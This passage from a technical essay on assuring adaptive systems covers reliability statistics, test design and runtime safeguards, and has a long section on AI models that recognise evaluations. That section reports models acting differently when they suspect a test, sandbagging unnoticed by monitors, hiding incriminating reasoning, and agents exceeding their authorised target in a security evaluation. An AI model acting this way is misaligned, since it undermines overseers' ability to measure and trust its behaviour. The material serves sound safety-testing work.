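The part in square brackets is the probability that the system is faulty despite its clean record. The rest is the probability that a faulty system has an accident within five periods. The risk is small when *s* is close to 0, because a faulty system would almost certainly have had an accident already, and when *s* is close to 1, because a faulty system will probably avoid one in the next five periods too. The risk is greatest, at 6%, when *s* is about 0.69, so the assessor can be at least 94% confident of five more periods without an accident, whatever the value of *s*.

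This method, called conservative Bayesian inference, is attractive because the assessor doesn't have to invent a probability for every possible failure rate. But somebody still has to justify the 90%, and the calculation assumes that accidents occur independently and that people keep using the system the same way. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions are realistic for a driverless crane or metro train, but much less so for a car that millions of people drive on public roads. A growing fleet also shortens the safe period. If vehicles join at a constant rate, one year without an accident covers about another 1.45 years instead of five.

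None of this allows runs of an old version to count as evidence for a new one. To count them, the assessor needs a reason to think that the change has not made the system worse, and the exact form of this belief matters a great deal. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, discuss a case in which favourable evidence about the old version reduces confidence in the new one.

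In a simplified example, an assessor is 90% sure that version B fails no more often than version A. That belief is compatible with a 90% chance that both versions fail once in 10,000 runs and a 10% chance that A never fails and B is dangerous. Now A completes 30,000 runs without a failure. This result has about a 5% chance if A fails once in 10,000 runs and is certain if A never fails. By Bayes's rule, the probability that B is dangerous rises from 10% to 69%. These beliefs are peculiar, but the assessor's original statement does not rule them out, so a conservative method has to allow for them.

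The problem disappears under a stronger assumption, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be 90% sure that B is no worse than A *whatever A's true failure rate is*. Adding an independent safety monitor that can only make the system safe qualifies, because B then fails on a subset of the inputs on which A failed. Replacing A with a different product from a more careful developer does not qualify. The assessor needs an engineering analysis of the change to decide whether it qualifies.

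When A has a very long clean record, the lowest confidence that B's failure probability is at most *p*, after *n* clean runs of B, is

*φ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*φ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

Here *φ* is the assessor's confidence in the improvement, and *ε* is a stricter limit that the assessor already thinks each version probably meets. With *φ* = 90%, *p* = 1 in 1,000 and *ε* = 1 in 10,000, the assessor is 95.7% confident in B after 1,000 clean runs of B. An assessor who had no record for A and started 80% confident in B would reach only 90.8%. A's record raises confidence as much as about 900 clean runs of B would, and it can't raise it by more than that, however long it gets.

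Systems that adapt themselves will often not meet the stronger assumption. A pump that narrows its own dose limits may meet it, but one that learns a new rate to improve glucose control probably does not, because a change that improves performance may not improve safety.

A change of surroundings raises the same problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a driverless car that has driven safely through the winter and must now drive in summer, when bad conditions are less common. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. They use the weaker assumption about improvement, so more winter evidence could eventually reverse the benefit. They also keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work.

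### Judging a result with no single right answer

To count failures, a tester must be able to recognise them. Often the tester can't write down the correct output in advance, because an agent can answer a refund request in thousands of acceptable ways and an adaptive pump may have several acceptable rates for the same night.

One solution is to check properties that must hold in every run. For example, the agent must never refund more than the customer paid, and the pump must never exceed the doctor's limit. A program can check these over thousands of runs. However, an agent that refused every refund would also satisfy the first property, so the checks also need to include things the system must do.

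*Metamorphic tests* check how two outputs relate to each other. The tester makes a change to the input whose effect is known, even though the correct output is not:

| System | Change to the input | Expected relation |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | Raise every glucose reading in the log by the same amount | The planned insulin rate does not fall |
| Pump | Move every date in the log forward by a week | The planned rate stays the same |
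| Agent | Reword the request without changing the facts | The customer gets the same refund |
| Agent | Add an unrelated past order to the customer's account | The customer gets the same refund |

Both runs have to start from the same stored state. Otherwise, if the system adapts after the first run, the tester can't tell whether the changed input or the adaptation caused a difference in the results. Metamorphic tests miss errors that affect both runs equally. A pump that always delivered half the right dose would pass both pump tests in the table.

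If the system makes random choices, a single pair of runs proves little, so the tester has to compare distributions of results. Suppose the agent approves the original request in 184 of 200 runs and the reworded one in 170 of 200. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 13 points, so the rewording probably does matter.

With only 50 runs of each, the agent might approve 46 in one set and 42 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would then run from about −5 to 21 percentage points. The data would be compatible with a drop of 20 points, though a careless tester might report no significant difference. It is better to decide before testing how large a difference is acceptable and to pass the agent only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

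Two versions can also have similar averages when one of them is occasionally dangerous. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For each value, it compares the share of each version's results that fall below it, and it reports the largest gap. With 200 runs of each version, it can reliably detect only gaps of more than about 14 percentage points, so it would usually miss a new version of the pump that delivered a dangerous dose once in 100 runs. Checking every run against a maximum dose would catch the first dangerous dose.

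### Choosing histories as well as inputs

A test of an adaptive system needs to specify the system's history as well as its input. The pump that learned a high rate while its user was taking steroids would pass any test that started from its factory settings.

Testers can pick histories at random from expected use or choose ones that seem likely to cause trouble. For the pump, the chosen histories might include an illness that begins and ends, a sensor that drifts slowly and a loss of power halfway through an adaptation. Choosing histories this way usually finds more faults, but only a random sample supports a claim such as "below 1% in normal use", and only if the system does not detect that it is being tested.

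A fixed set of troublesome histories gets less useful as the system adapts to it. In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (2018), Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues propose developing the tests alongside the system, which they call *scenario coevolution*. Each scenario records a situation, what the system did, whether it met its goal and how well it scored. Developers train the system on its hard cases, then a search program looks for harder ones, and the cycle repeats.

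Their framework keeps the tests from getting easier by requiring that, for every scenario in the old set, the new set contain one with the same goal and at least as high a required score. Testers also keep old scenarios and rerun them, since a system that learns something new may lose an old ability. For the pump, the steroid history would stay in the set permanently, and the search might vary the length of the treatment or add a second illness.

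The proposal is a framework, not an experiment, so it does not establish how well the arms race works in practice. Gabor and colleagues use scenarios both to train the system and to test it, but a good score on a training scenario is weak evidence of how the system will perform on new ones. The search also favours hard cases, so the failure rate among them is not the failure rate in use. A tester who also wants to estimate the failure rate in use should keep a separate random sample of histories that neither the system nor the search program has seen.

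### Dependent runs and resets

Suppose ten patients wear the pump for 30 nights each and nothing goes wrong. If the 300 nights are independent, they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% a night. But nights with the same patient share a body, a sensor and whatever the pump has learned. If these fully determine whether the pump fails, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the bound rises to 26%. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between, and more nights with the same ten patients would do little to show where.

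*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, when an assessor has even some doubt that tests are independent, confidence calculated conservatively rises to a peak as clean tests accumulate and then falls towards zero, while the usual calculation approaches certainty. The fall occurs because a very long run of successes may be a sign that the tests keep repeating one another. However, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that clean tests cannot undermine confidence in this way if the assessor thinks the system might have no faults at all, as with a very simple protection system for a nuclear reactor.

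Testers often reset a system before each run to keep the runs independent. In an adaptive system, this can remove the behaviour they need to test. The pump in the earlier example lowered its rate only after three nights of low glucose. If a tester resets it every morning, 300 nights of testing repeat the first night 300 times and never reach the adapted rate. The same problem occurs when an agent keeps notes between tasks in real use but starts every test with an empty memory.

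The solution is to treat a whole history as one run. The tester resets the pump between histories but never within one, and counts a history as a failure if anything goes wrong during it. If 300 independent 60-night histories all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of a failure in such a history is below 1%. That takes 18,000 nights, or about 49 years with a single pump, so most of the histories must come from many pumps running at once or from simulated patients.

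## Testing a system that can recognise a test

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the cars' software detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

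In a laboratory test, the car stands on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds. The software checked signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On rollers, the wheels turn for a long time while nobody steers, which rarely happens on a road. A few fixed rules were enough to detect this. The software did not learn or have intentions of its own, and it ranked barely above reacting to stimuli on the scale of self-awareness.

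Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software, because every run contained the same cues. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the first doubts came from a 2014 analysis by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They used portable instruments to measure the exhaust of cars in use and found far more nitrogen oxides than the laboratory results implied. Regulators then investigated and uncovered the software. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the notice covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015.

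Volkswagen built its software to deceive, but a system can also behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Suppose an insulin pump learns how strongly its patient responds to each dose. On a test bench, the insulin drips into a beaker, and the simulated glucose readings may not respond to the doses. The pump could then learn that insulin has no effect and dose in a way it never would with a patient.

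### How recognition distorts a failure rate

Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it treats the other 20% as real, so it misbehaves in 0.2 × 5% = 1% of tests. If it also mistakes 10% of real requests for tests, it misbehaves in 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% of real requests, four and a half times the rate measured in testing.

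More generally, let *s* be the share of tests that the model takes for tests and *f* the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Let *q*<sub>real</sub> and *q*<sub>test</sub> be its misbehaviour rates when it thinks a case is real and when it thinks it is a test. If the tests otherwise resemble real use, then

rate in use − rate in testing = (*s* − *f*)(*q*<sub>real</sub> − *q*<sub>test</sub>).

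In the example, the difference is 0.7 × 5% = 3.5 percentage points. It is zero if the model suspects tests and real cases equally often, or if its suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour. It can be negative, because a model might misbehave more freely when it thinks it is in a simulation.

Recognition also means that each run provides less evidence about failures in use. Normally, 300 clean runs would support a failure rate below 1%, but the model took only about 60 of these runs to be real. Those 60 support an upper bound of only about 5% on *q*<sub>real</sub>, and so about 4.5% on the failure rate in use.

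### Whether language models can tell

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to classify them (design summarised in *EvalDetectBench*; Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

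An AUROC does not give *s* and *f* directly, but it can be roughly converted if the ratings for tests and real cases follow bell curves of equal width. A model that wrongly suspects 10% of real cases would then recognise about 53% of tests if its AUROC were 0.83, and about 85% if it were 0.95.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

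The scores also depend a good deal on how they are measured. A fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by up to 0.08, so the questions were chosen separately for each model. Every model rated transcripts produced by Claude as more like real use than those produced by GPT or Gemini. A tester who compares one company's tests with another company's real traffic may therefore be measuring writing style. The method assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

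Open models, whose weights anyone can download, seem to be worse at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them on chat transcripts. Only 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Much of this ability came from recognising format. On prompts where a test could look like casual chat and a real request could look like an exam question, the best score fell to 0.622. One model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

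That result is encouraging for testers who can disguise the format of their tests, but a system that recognises only the format can still do harm, as Volkswagen's software did.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, provides the closest real counterpart to the arithmetic above. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of the model's work. They classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of these judgements relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the copies mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

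If the model recognised tests this reliably while working on a task, and misbehaved only when it thought a case was real, conventional testing could understate its misbehaviour by a factor of 86 or more. However, the copies had the whole transcript and a direct question to answer, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether the task is a test.

### What a model's remarks reveal

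Some models mention unprompted that they may be being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval task that somebody might have inserted a sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that such remarks became more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its earlier models.

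How often a model mentions that it may be in a test is a poor measure of how well it can recognise one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. When the models reasoned before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet the Opus model was slightly better at identifying tests when the researchers asked.

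In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity to calculate a direction that should separate the two situations. At the best layer of each model, this direction distinguished real chats from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty test contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested.

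The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in most of the models it was no stronger than for a random direction. Models may often recognise tests without saying so. The direction may also partly capture something else, such as the style of the prompt, which would fit Nayan and colleagues' findings about format.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards whether it recognised a test does not reveal whether it did so while responding to the original prompt, because the question itself may have raised the idea. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model called Beam mentions tests in evaluations and in real traffic, warns that a model's not mentioning a test is not evidence that it was unaware of the test.

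### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To estimate *q*<sub>real</sub> − *q*<sub>test</sub>, researchers need to change what the model believes about the situation while keeping the task the same. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different framing. The models complied with 18.0% of requests when the prompt was plain, 13.2% when it warned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real.

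The drop from 18.0% to 13.2% doesn't prove that models behave better under test. Describing the situation as real reduced compliance even more, so both additions may simply have made the models more cautious. Compliance was one percentage point higher with "graded" than with "real", whereas Volkswagen's cars behaved better under test. Averages can also hide large effects in particular models, such as the one whose compliance rose by 30 points when the situation was called hypothetical.

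Other studies have found small effects in most models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which remarks about being tested had limited effect on behaviour.

The evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is stronger for some advanced models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that awareness of a test made covert misbehaviour less likely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with Sonnet 4.5's remarks about tests. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take harmful actions. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on a similar experiment with Claude Mythos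 Preview, describes more cooperation with misuse but limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The effect measured for one kind of misbehaviour may therefore differ for another.

### Building tests from real use

One way to reduce *s* is to make tests out of real cases. Williams and colleagues take a ChatGPT conversation with an older model, remove identifying details and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so anyone with the data can see how well the tests predicted its misbehaviour.

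The tests looked much more like real use. On three measures of awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The forecasts of misbehaviour were more mixed. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's.

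The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the real service, so a test can be inaccurate even when it is hard to recognise.

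Replaying conversations is harder with agents, because their actions change files and databases. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI used another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

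The UK institute had to invent scenarios for testing whether a model would sabotage safety research, because nobody has a stock of ordinary conversations in which a model had a good opportunity to do so. To make the setting realistic, Souly and colleagues copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When they ran ordinary programming tasks in this setting, the best model could pick out the simulated run from a pair only 62% of the time. It still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often because they were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

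Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by a fake-looking environment, which a better simulation can remove, from suspicion caused by the task itself. Suspicion caused by the task may do no harm if the task would look just as suspicious in real use, since *s* and *f* would then be equal. But models rarely face such tasks in real use at present, so testers can't measure *f* for those tasks.

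Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero after researchers made the environment more realistic and gave the agents fewer nudges to misbehave. Because they changed both things, it is unclear how much of the earlier sabotage came from the artificial setting.

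### Comparing tests with monitored use

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by comparing how its cars behaved under test with how they behaved on the road, and developers can make the same comparison with a released model. This works even if nobody knows which cues the system uses to recognise a test. The portable instruments used on the road measured the exhaust directly, so the car's software could not falsify the readings.

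Monitoring an AI model is harder, partly because deception may be visible only in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Astra could also underperform on tests without the monitors noticing when OpenAI instructed it to. If a monitor misses misbehaviour both before and after release, the measured rates of misbehaviour will be low and similar in both periods.

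Another limitation is that OpenAI can check its forecasts against its own traffic, while outside testers often have to rely on public collections of conversations. When Williams and colleagues used one such collection, from 2023 and 2024, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The comparison comes too late to protect the first users, whoever does it, as it did for people who breathed the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars.

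### Altering what the model represents

If testers have access to a model's internal activity, they can try to make the model respond to a test as if it were in real use. They find a direction in that activity associated with tests, as Heidari and colleagues did, and push the activity away from it while the model responds. If misbehaviour increases, the ordinary test probably missed some of it.

A result in which nothing changes is hard to interpret. Heidari and colleagues could make models mention tests more often by pushing towards the test side of their direction. Pushing the other way did not consistently reduce these remarks, which were already rare, so the experiment does not show that test awareness can be switched off. Strong pushes also damaged the output, and one model sometimes returned nothing. Even a successful push may change more than test awareness, so an increase in misbehaviour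 could be a side effect. Control pushes in random directions help to rule this out.

### How much a clean result is worth

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Astra's system card cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on awareness.

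A sceptic would go further and argue that such a result is close to worthless. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real and in none of the others. A safe model always gets through 300 tests without misbehaving. The effect of a clean result depends on how many tests the dangerous model would recognise:

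| Share of tests recognised | Chance that the dangerous model passes all 300 | Tester's probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| 80% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 98.9% | 85% | 8.6% |

In the bottom row, the tester has learned almost nothing. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model because the model referred to being tested so often. This appears to be Apollo Research's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026).

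Testers can limit the error by measuring both factors in the formula. If the model suspects 5.38% of real conversations, and realistic tests raise this by a factor of 2.6 at most, it suspects no more than 14% of the tests. Even if it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, its misbehaviour rate in use is at most about 1.1 times the measured rate. The second factor can also limit the error. If the model's misbehaviour rate differs by at most one percentage point between conversations it believes are real and those it believes are tests, the error cannot exceed one point, even if the model recognises every test.

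The reply seems right for common misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, because testers can build realistic tests from large amounts of real data and check their forecasts after release. But if the requirement is one failure in 10,000, an error of one percentage point is 100 times the permitted failure rate. Replayed conversations have a similar weakness with rare events. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

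The limits are also weakest for a model that misbehaves only when it is almost certain it will not be caught. An experiment that fails to convince the model of this will find no difference in behaviour, so the estimate of *q*<sub>real</sub> − *q*<sub>test</sub> will be too low. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warn that their tests might miss such a model. A verifier who cannot rule out such a model needs restrictions on what the system can do that hold whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

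## Checking and limiting the system while it runs

When test results may not carry over to real use, a system needs safeguards that work while it runs. Engineers have two main ways to provide them. They can repeat the verification during operation, using current data, so that the system adopts only configurations that pass. Or they can leave the complex part unverified and surround it with a simple, verified component that limits what it can do.

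### Repeating the verification with current data

Verification before release depends on assumptions about the environment, and some of them stop being true. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, write the aim of verification as

*S*, *D* ⊨ *R*,

which means that the requirements *R* follow from the software's specification *S* together with the assumptions *D* about its environment. If *D* changes, *R* may no longer follow, even though the software is the same.

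Their remedy is a loop like the one on the DeltaIoT sensor network, with a model checker inside it. The software updates the probabilities in its model from what it observes and rechecks the requirements. If the current configuration fails any of them, the software switches to one that meets them all.

Their example is a medical service that analyses patients' data and sometimes calls an outside company's alarm service. The analysis fails with probability *y* = 0.0015. When it works, it leads to an alarm with probability 0.12, and the alarm service fails with probability *x* = 0.04. The requirement is that no more than 0.5% of analyses end in a failed alarm. The model gives

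(1 − *y*) × 0.12 × *x* = 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04 ≈ 0.48%,

so the service passes, but only just. If the alarm service's failure rate rises from 4% to 4.2%, the result is 0.503% and the software has to look for another alarm company.

Patients can also call for an alarm themselves. If those calls start to fail, the estimate of *x* rises, so the software can predict that the requirement is about to be violated before any analysis has led to a failed alarm.

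The estimate lags behind changes in the true failure rate. Suppose the initial estimate of 4% carries as much weight as 1,000 observed calls, and the true rate then jumps to 10%. On average, the estimate passes the critical value of 4.17% after about 30 more calls. If the true rate rises only to 5%, this takes about 210 calls, and until then the software keeps approving a configuration that breaks the requirement. Giving old observations less weight shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

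The model contains estimates, so this kind of checking does not give "irrefutable proof" that the new configuration is correct, although Calinescu and colleagues say it does.

### How long the check takes

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) reports measured times for a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle must take at least 20 measurements per 10 metres travelled without using too much energy, and it can change its speed and which sensors are on. When one sensor deteriorated, the original configuration would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 metres, so the vehicle switched to a different sensor and continued at 3.2 m/s. When two deteriorated, it slowed to 2.1 m/s and used only the third. In further experiments, whenever no configuration met the requirements, the vehicle stopped until a sensor recovered.

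On a laptop, checking one configuration took less than 10 milliseconds and checking all of them took less than 1.5 seconds. At its initial speed of 2.8 m/s, the vehicle travels about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds, which hardly matters for an ocean survey, but a car at 30 m/s would travel 45 metres in a configuration that there was already reason to reject. The checking time also grows exponentially with the number of sensors, so the method suits systems with up to a few hundred configurations.

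A larger version of DeltaIoT has 37 sensors and 4,096 configurations. Checking them all at the original network's rate of 216 configurations in 37 seconds would take almost 12 minutes, longer than the cycle of nine and a half minutes. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (2022) therefore uses a neural network to filter the configurations before model checking. The neural network keeps training on the model checker's results.

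*Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration* proposes three other ways to save time: store recent results, use idle time to check conditions close to the current ones, and accept the first configuration that is nearly as good as the best. The third reduces performance somewhat but doesn't affect safety, because the chosen configuration must still pass verification.

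A model checker can also do most of the computation before deployment. In the medical example, it can derive the formula for failed alarms once, and the software then only has to insert new values of *x* and *y*. Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra (2023) take a similar approach in *Enforcing Resilience in Cyber-physical Systems via Equilibrium Verification at Runtime*. Their model checker works out beforehand which ranges of the uncertain quantities satisfy the requirements. The running system estimates those quantities and tests whether they are still in range. If they aren't, it picks the actions most likely to keep it within the acceptable region.

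Every method needs a fallback for when time runs out or no configuration passes. Keeping the current configuration is a poor choice, since the system usually starts a search because that configuration has failed. The fallback may be needed quite often. In the simulations by Vázquez and colleagues, for example, the ship found no acceptable controller in six of 20 cases. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for an underwater vehicle, but not for an aeroplane in flight.

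### Four stages of an adaptation

A check before a change can miss problems that appear only afterwards. Tavčar and Horváth (2020), in *How Can a Smart Cyber-Physical System Validate Its Run-Time Adaptation Actions*, therefore divide self-adaptation into planning, verifying, executing and validating. For an insulin pump that wants to lower its night-time rate, the stages could be as follows:

1. **Planning.** The pump proposes to lower the rate between 2 and 4 a.m. from 1.0 to 0.8 units an hour.
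2. **Verifying.** It confirms that 0.8 is within the doctor's limits and uses the latest log to forecast whether the patient's glucose will stay in range.
3. **Executing.** It replaces the schedule between two doses, so that it neither skips nor repeats one.
4. **Validating.** Over the next few nights, it compares the readings with the forecast and restores the old rate if they disagree.

Tavčar and Horváth want the second stage to run with little or no outside help, finish in the time available, leave normal operation undisturbed and send its findings back to the planner. They note that mainstream model checkers were not designed for this use.

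The validating stage tests the pump's model as well as its plan. If the forecast was wrong because the patient had started taking steroids, the readings will differ from the forecast. But by then the patient has already spent a night on the new rate, so validation is suitable for small, reversible changes but not for finding out whether a new emergency-braking rule works.

A running system can also go wrong when every component is sound. Esterle, Porter and Woodcock (2021), in *Verification and Uncertainties in Self-integrating System*, describe software with three components, one of which controls the other two. If the system replaces the controller while running, the new version inherits the other two in whatever state they are in. That combination of states may be untested, and replacing the controller one second later could produce a different one. They conclude that testing can't cover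 every case, and that the programming method has to guarantee that the components' states are compatible.

The model may be wrong too. Esterle and colleagues discuss digital twins, simulations that run alongside a real machine and predict what it should do. A twin never matches the machine exactly, because sensors are noisy and the simulation is approximate. They suggest measuring the normal range of these differences and correcting the model or the machine when a difference falls outside it. This should catch gradual changes such as motor wear. The method gives no warning of a hazard that the model leaves out and that has not yet affected any reading.

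### A simple backup for a complex controller

The second way to assure a system during operation does not require a model of the complex controller. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex, which has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects which one runs the system. Even if the complex controller is badly programmed or has learned poor behavior, the simple controller can keep the system safe as long as the switch acts in time.

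Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new, while its secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747, which engineers had understood for decades. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could stabilise it.

Engineers can calculate such a range with a quantity *V* like the one in the stability proof for a self-tuning controller. Suppose *V* never increases while the backup is in charge, and every state in which *V* is at most *c* is safe. If the backup takes over in any of those states, it can keep the system safe, so the switch has to hand over control before *V* exceeds *c*.

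*Run-time assurance* is the broader name for monitoring a complex controller and switching to a simpler, verified one before the system crosses a safety limit. Some versions adjust the complex controller's commands instead of replacing it.

This approach also makes the reliability target easier to test. Suppose the complex controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to deal with it once in 10,000 times. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is one in 10 million hours. Nobody could measure that rate directly, but testers can support the one-in-10,000 figure by running about 30,000 realistic emergencies in which the monitor and backup never fail.

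The accident rate still depends on how often the complex controller does something dangerous. If the controller adapts and starts doing so once every ten hours, the accident rate rises a hundredfold, even though the backup is as good as before. A verifier should therefore ask for a limit on how often the backup has to intervene, and for a review if the system exceeds it.

### Working out when to switch

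Suppose a self-driving vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The vehicle covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres before it starts to brake and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking, so it needs 15 metres to stop.

Switching to the backup at 15 metres would be too late. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle can travel a metre between checks. It might be 15.01 metres from the obstacle at one check, which is still acceptable, and 14.01 metres at the next. The backup must therefore take over at the first check that finds the obstacle 16 metres away or less.

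The 16 metres depend on everything in the calculation:

| Change to the example | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| None | 16 m |
| The sensor can overestimate the distance by 0.5 m | 16.5 m |
| The complex controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² until the switch | 16.8 m |
| The monitor checks every 0.5 s | 20 m |
| The road is wet and the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s² | 26 m |
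| The vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s | 52 m |

A vehicle that used the 16-metre rule on the wet road could hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even if the monitor, switch and backup all worked as designed. So run-time assurance needs a model of the environment too, though a smaller one than the first approach needs, because it only has to describe how the vehicle stops.

Engineers could set the distance at 60 metres to be safe in all these conditions. But the backup would then take over so often that the complex controller would be of little use, and the people in charge might be tempted to disable the monitor.

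### Results from flight

The best-known success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing in F-16 fighters in 2014. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2023) use it as an example in *Runtime Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The human pilot is the part that nobody can verify. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up now and compares that path with a digital map of the ground. If the pilot has not pulled up when it is almost too late to avoid a crash, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5*g* and returns control to the pilot.

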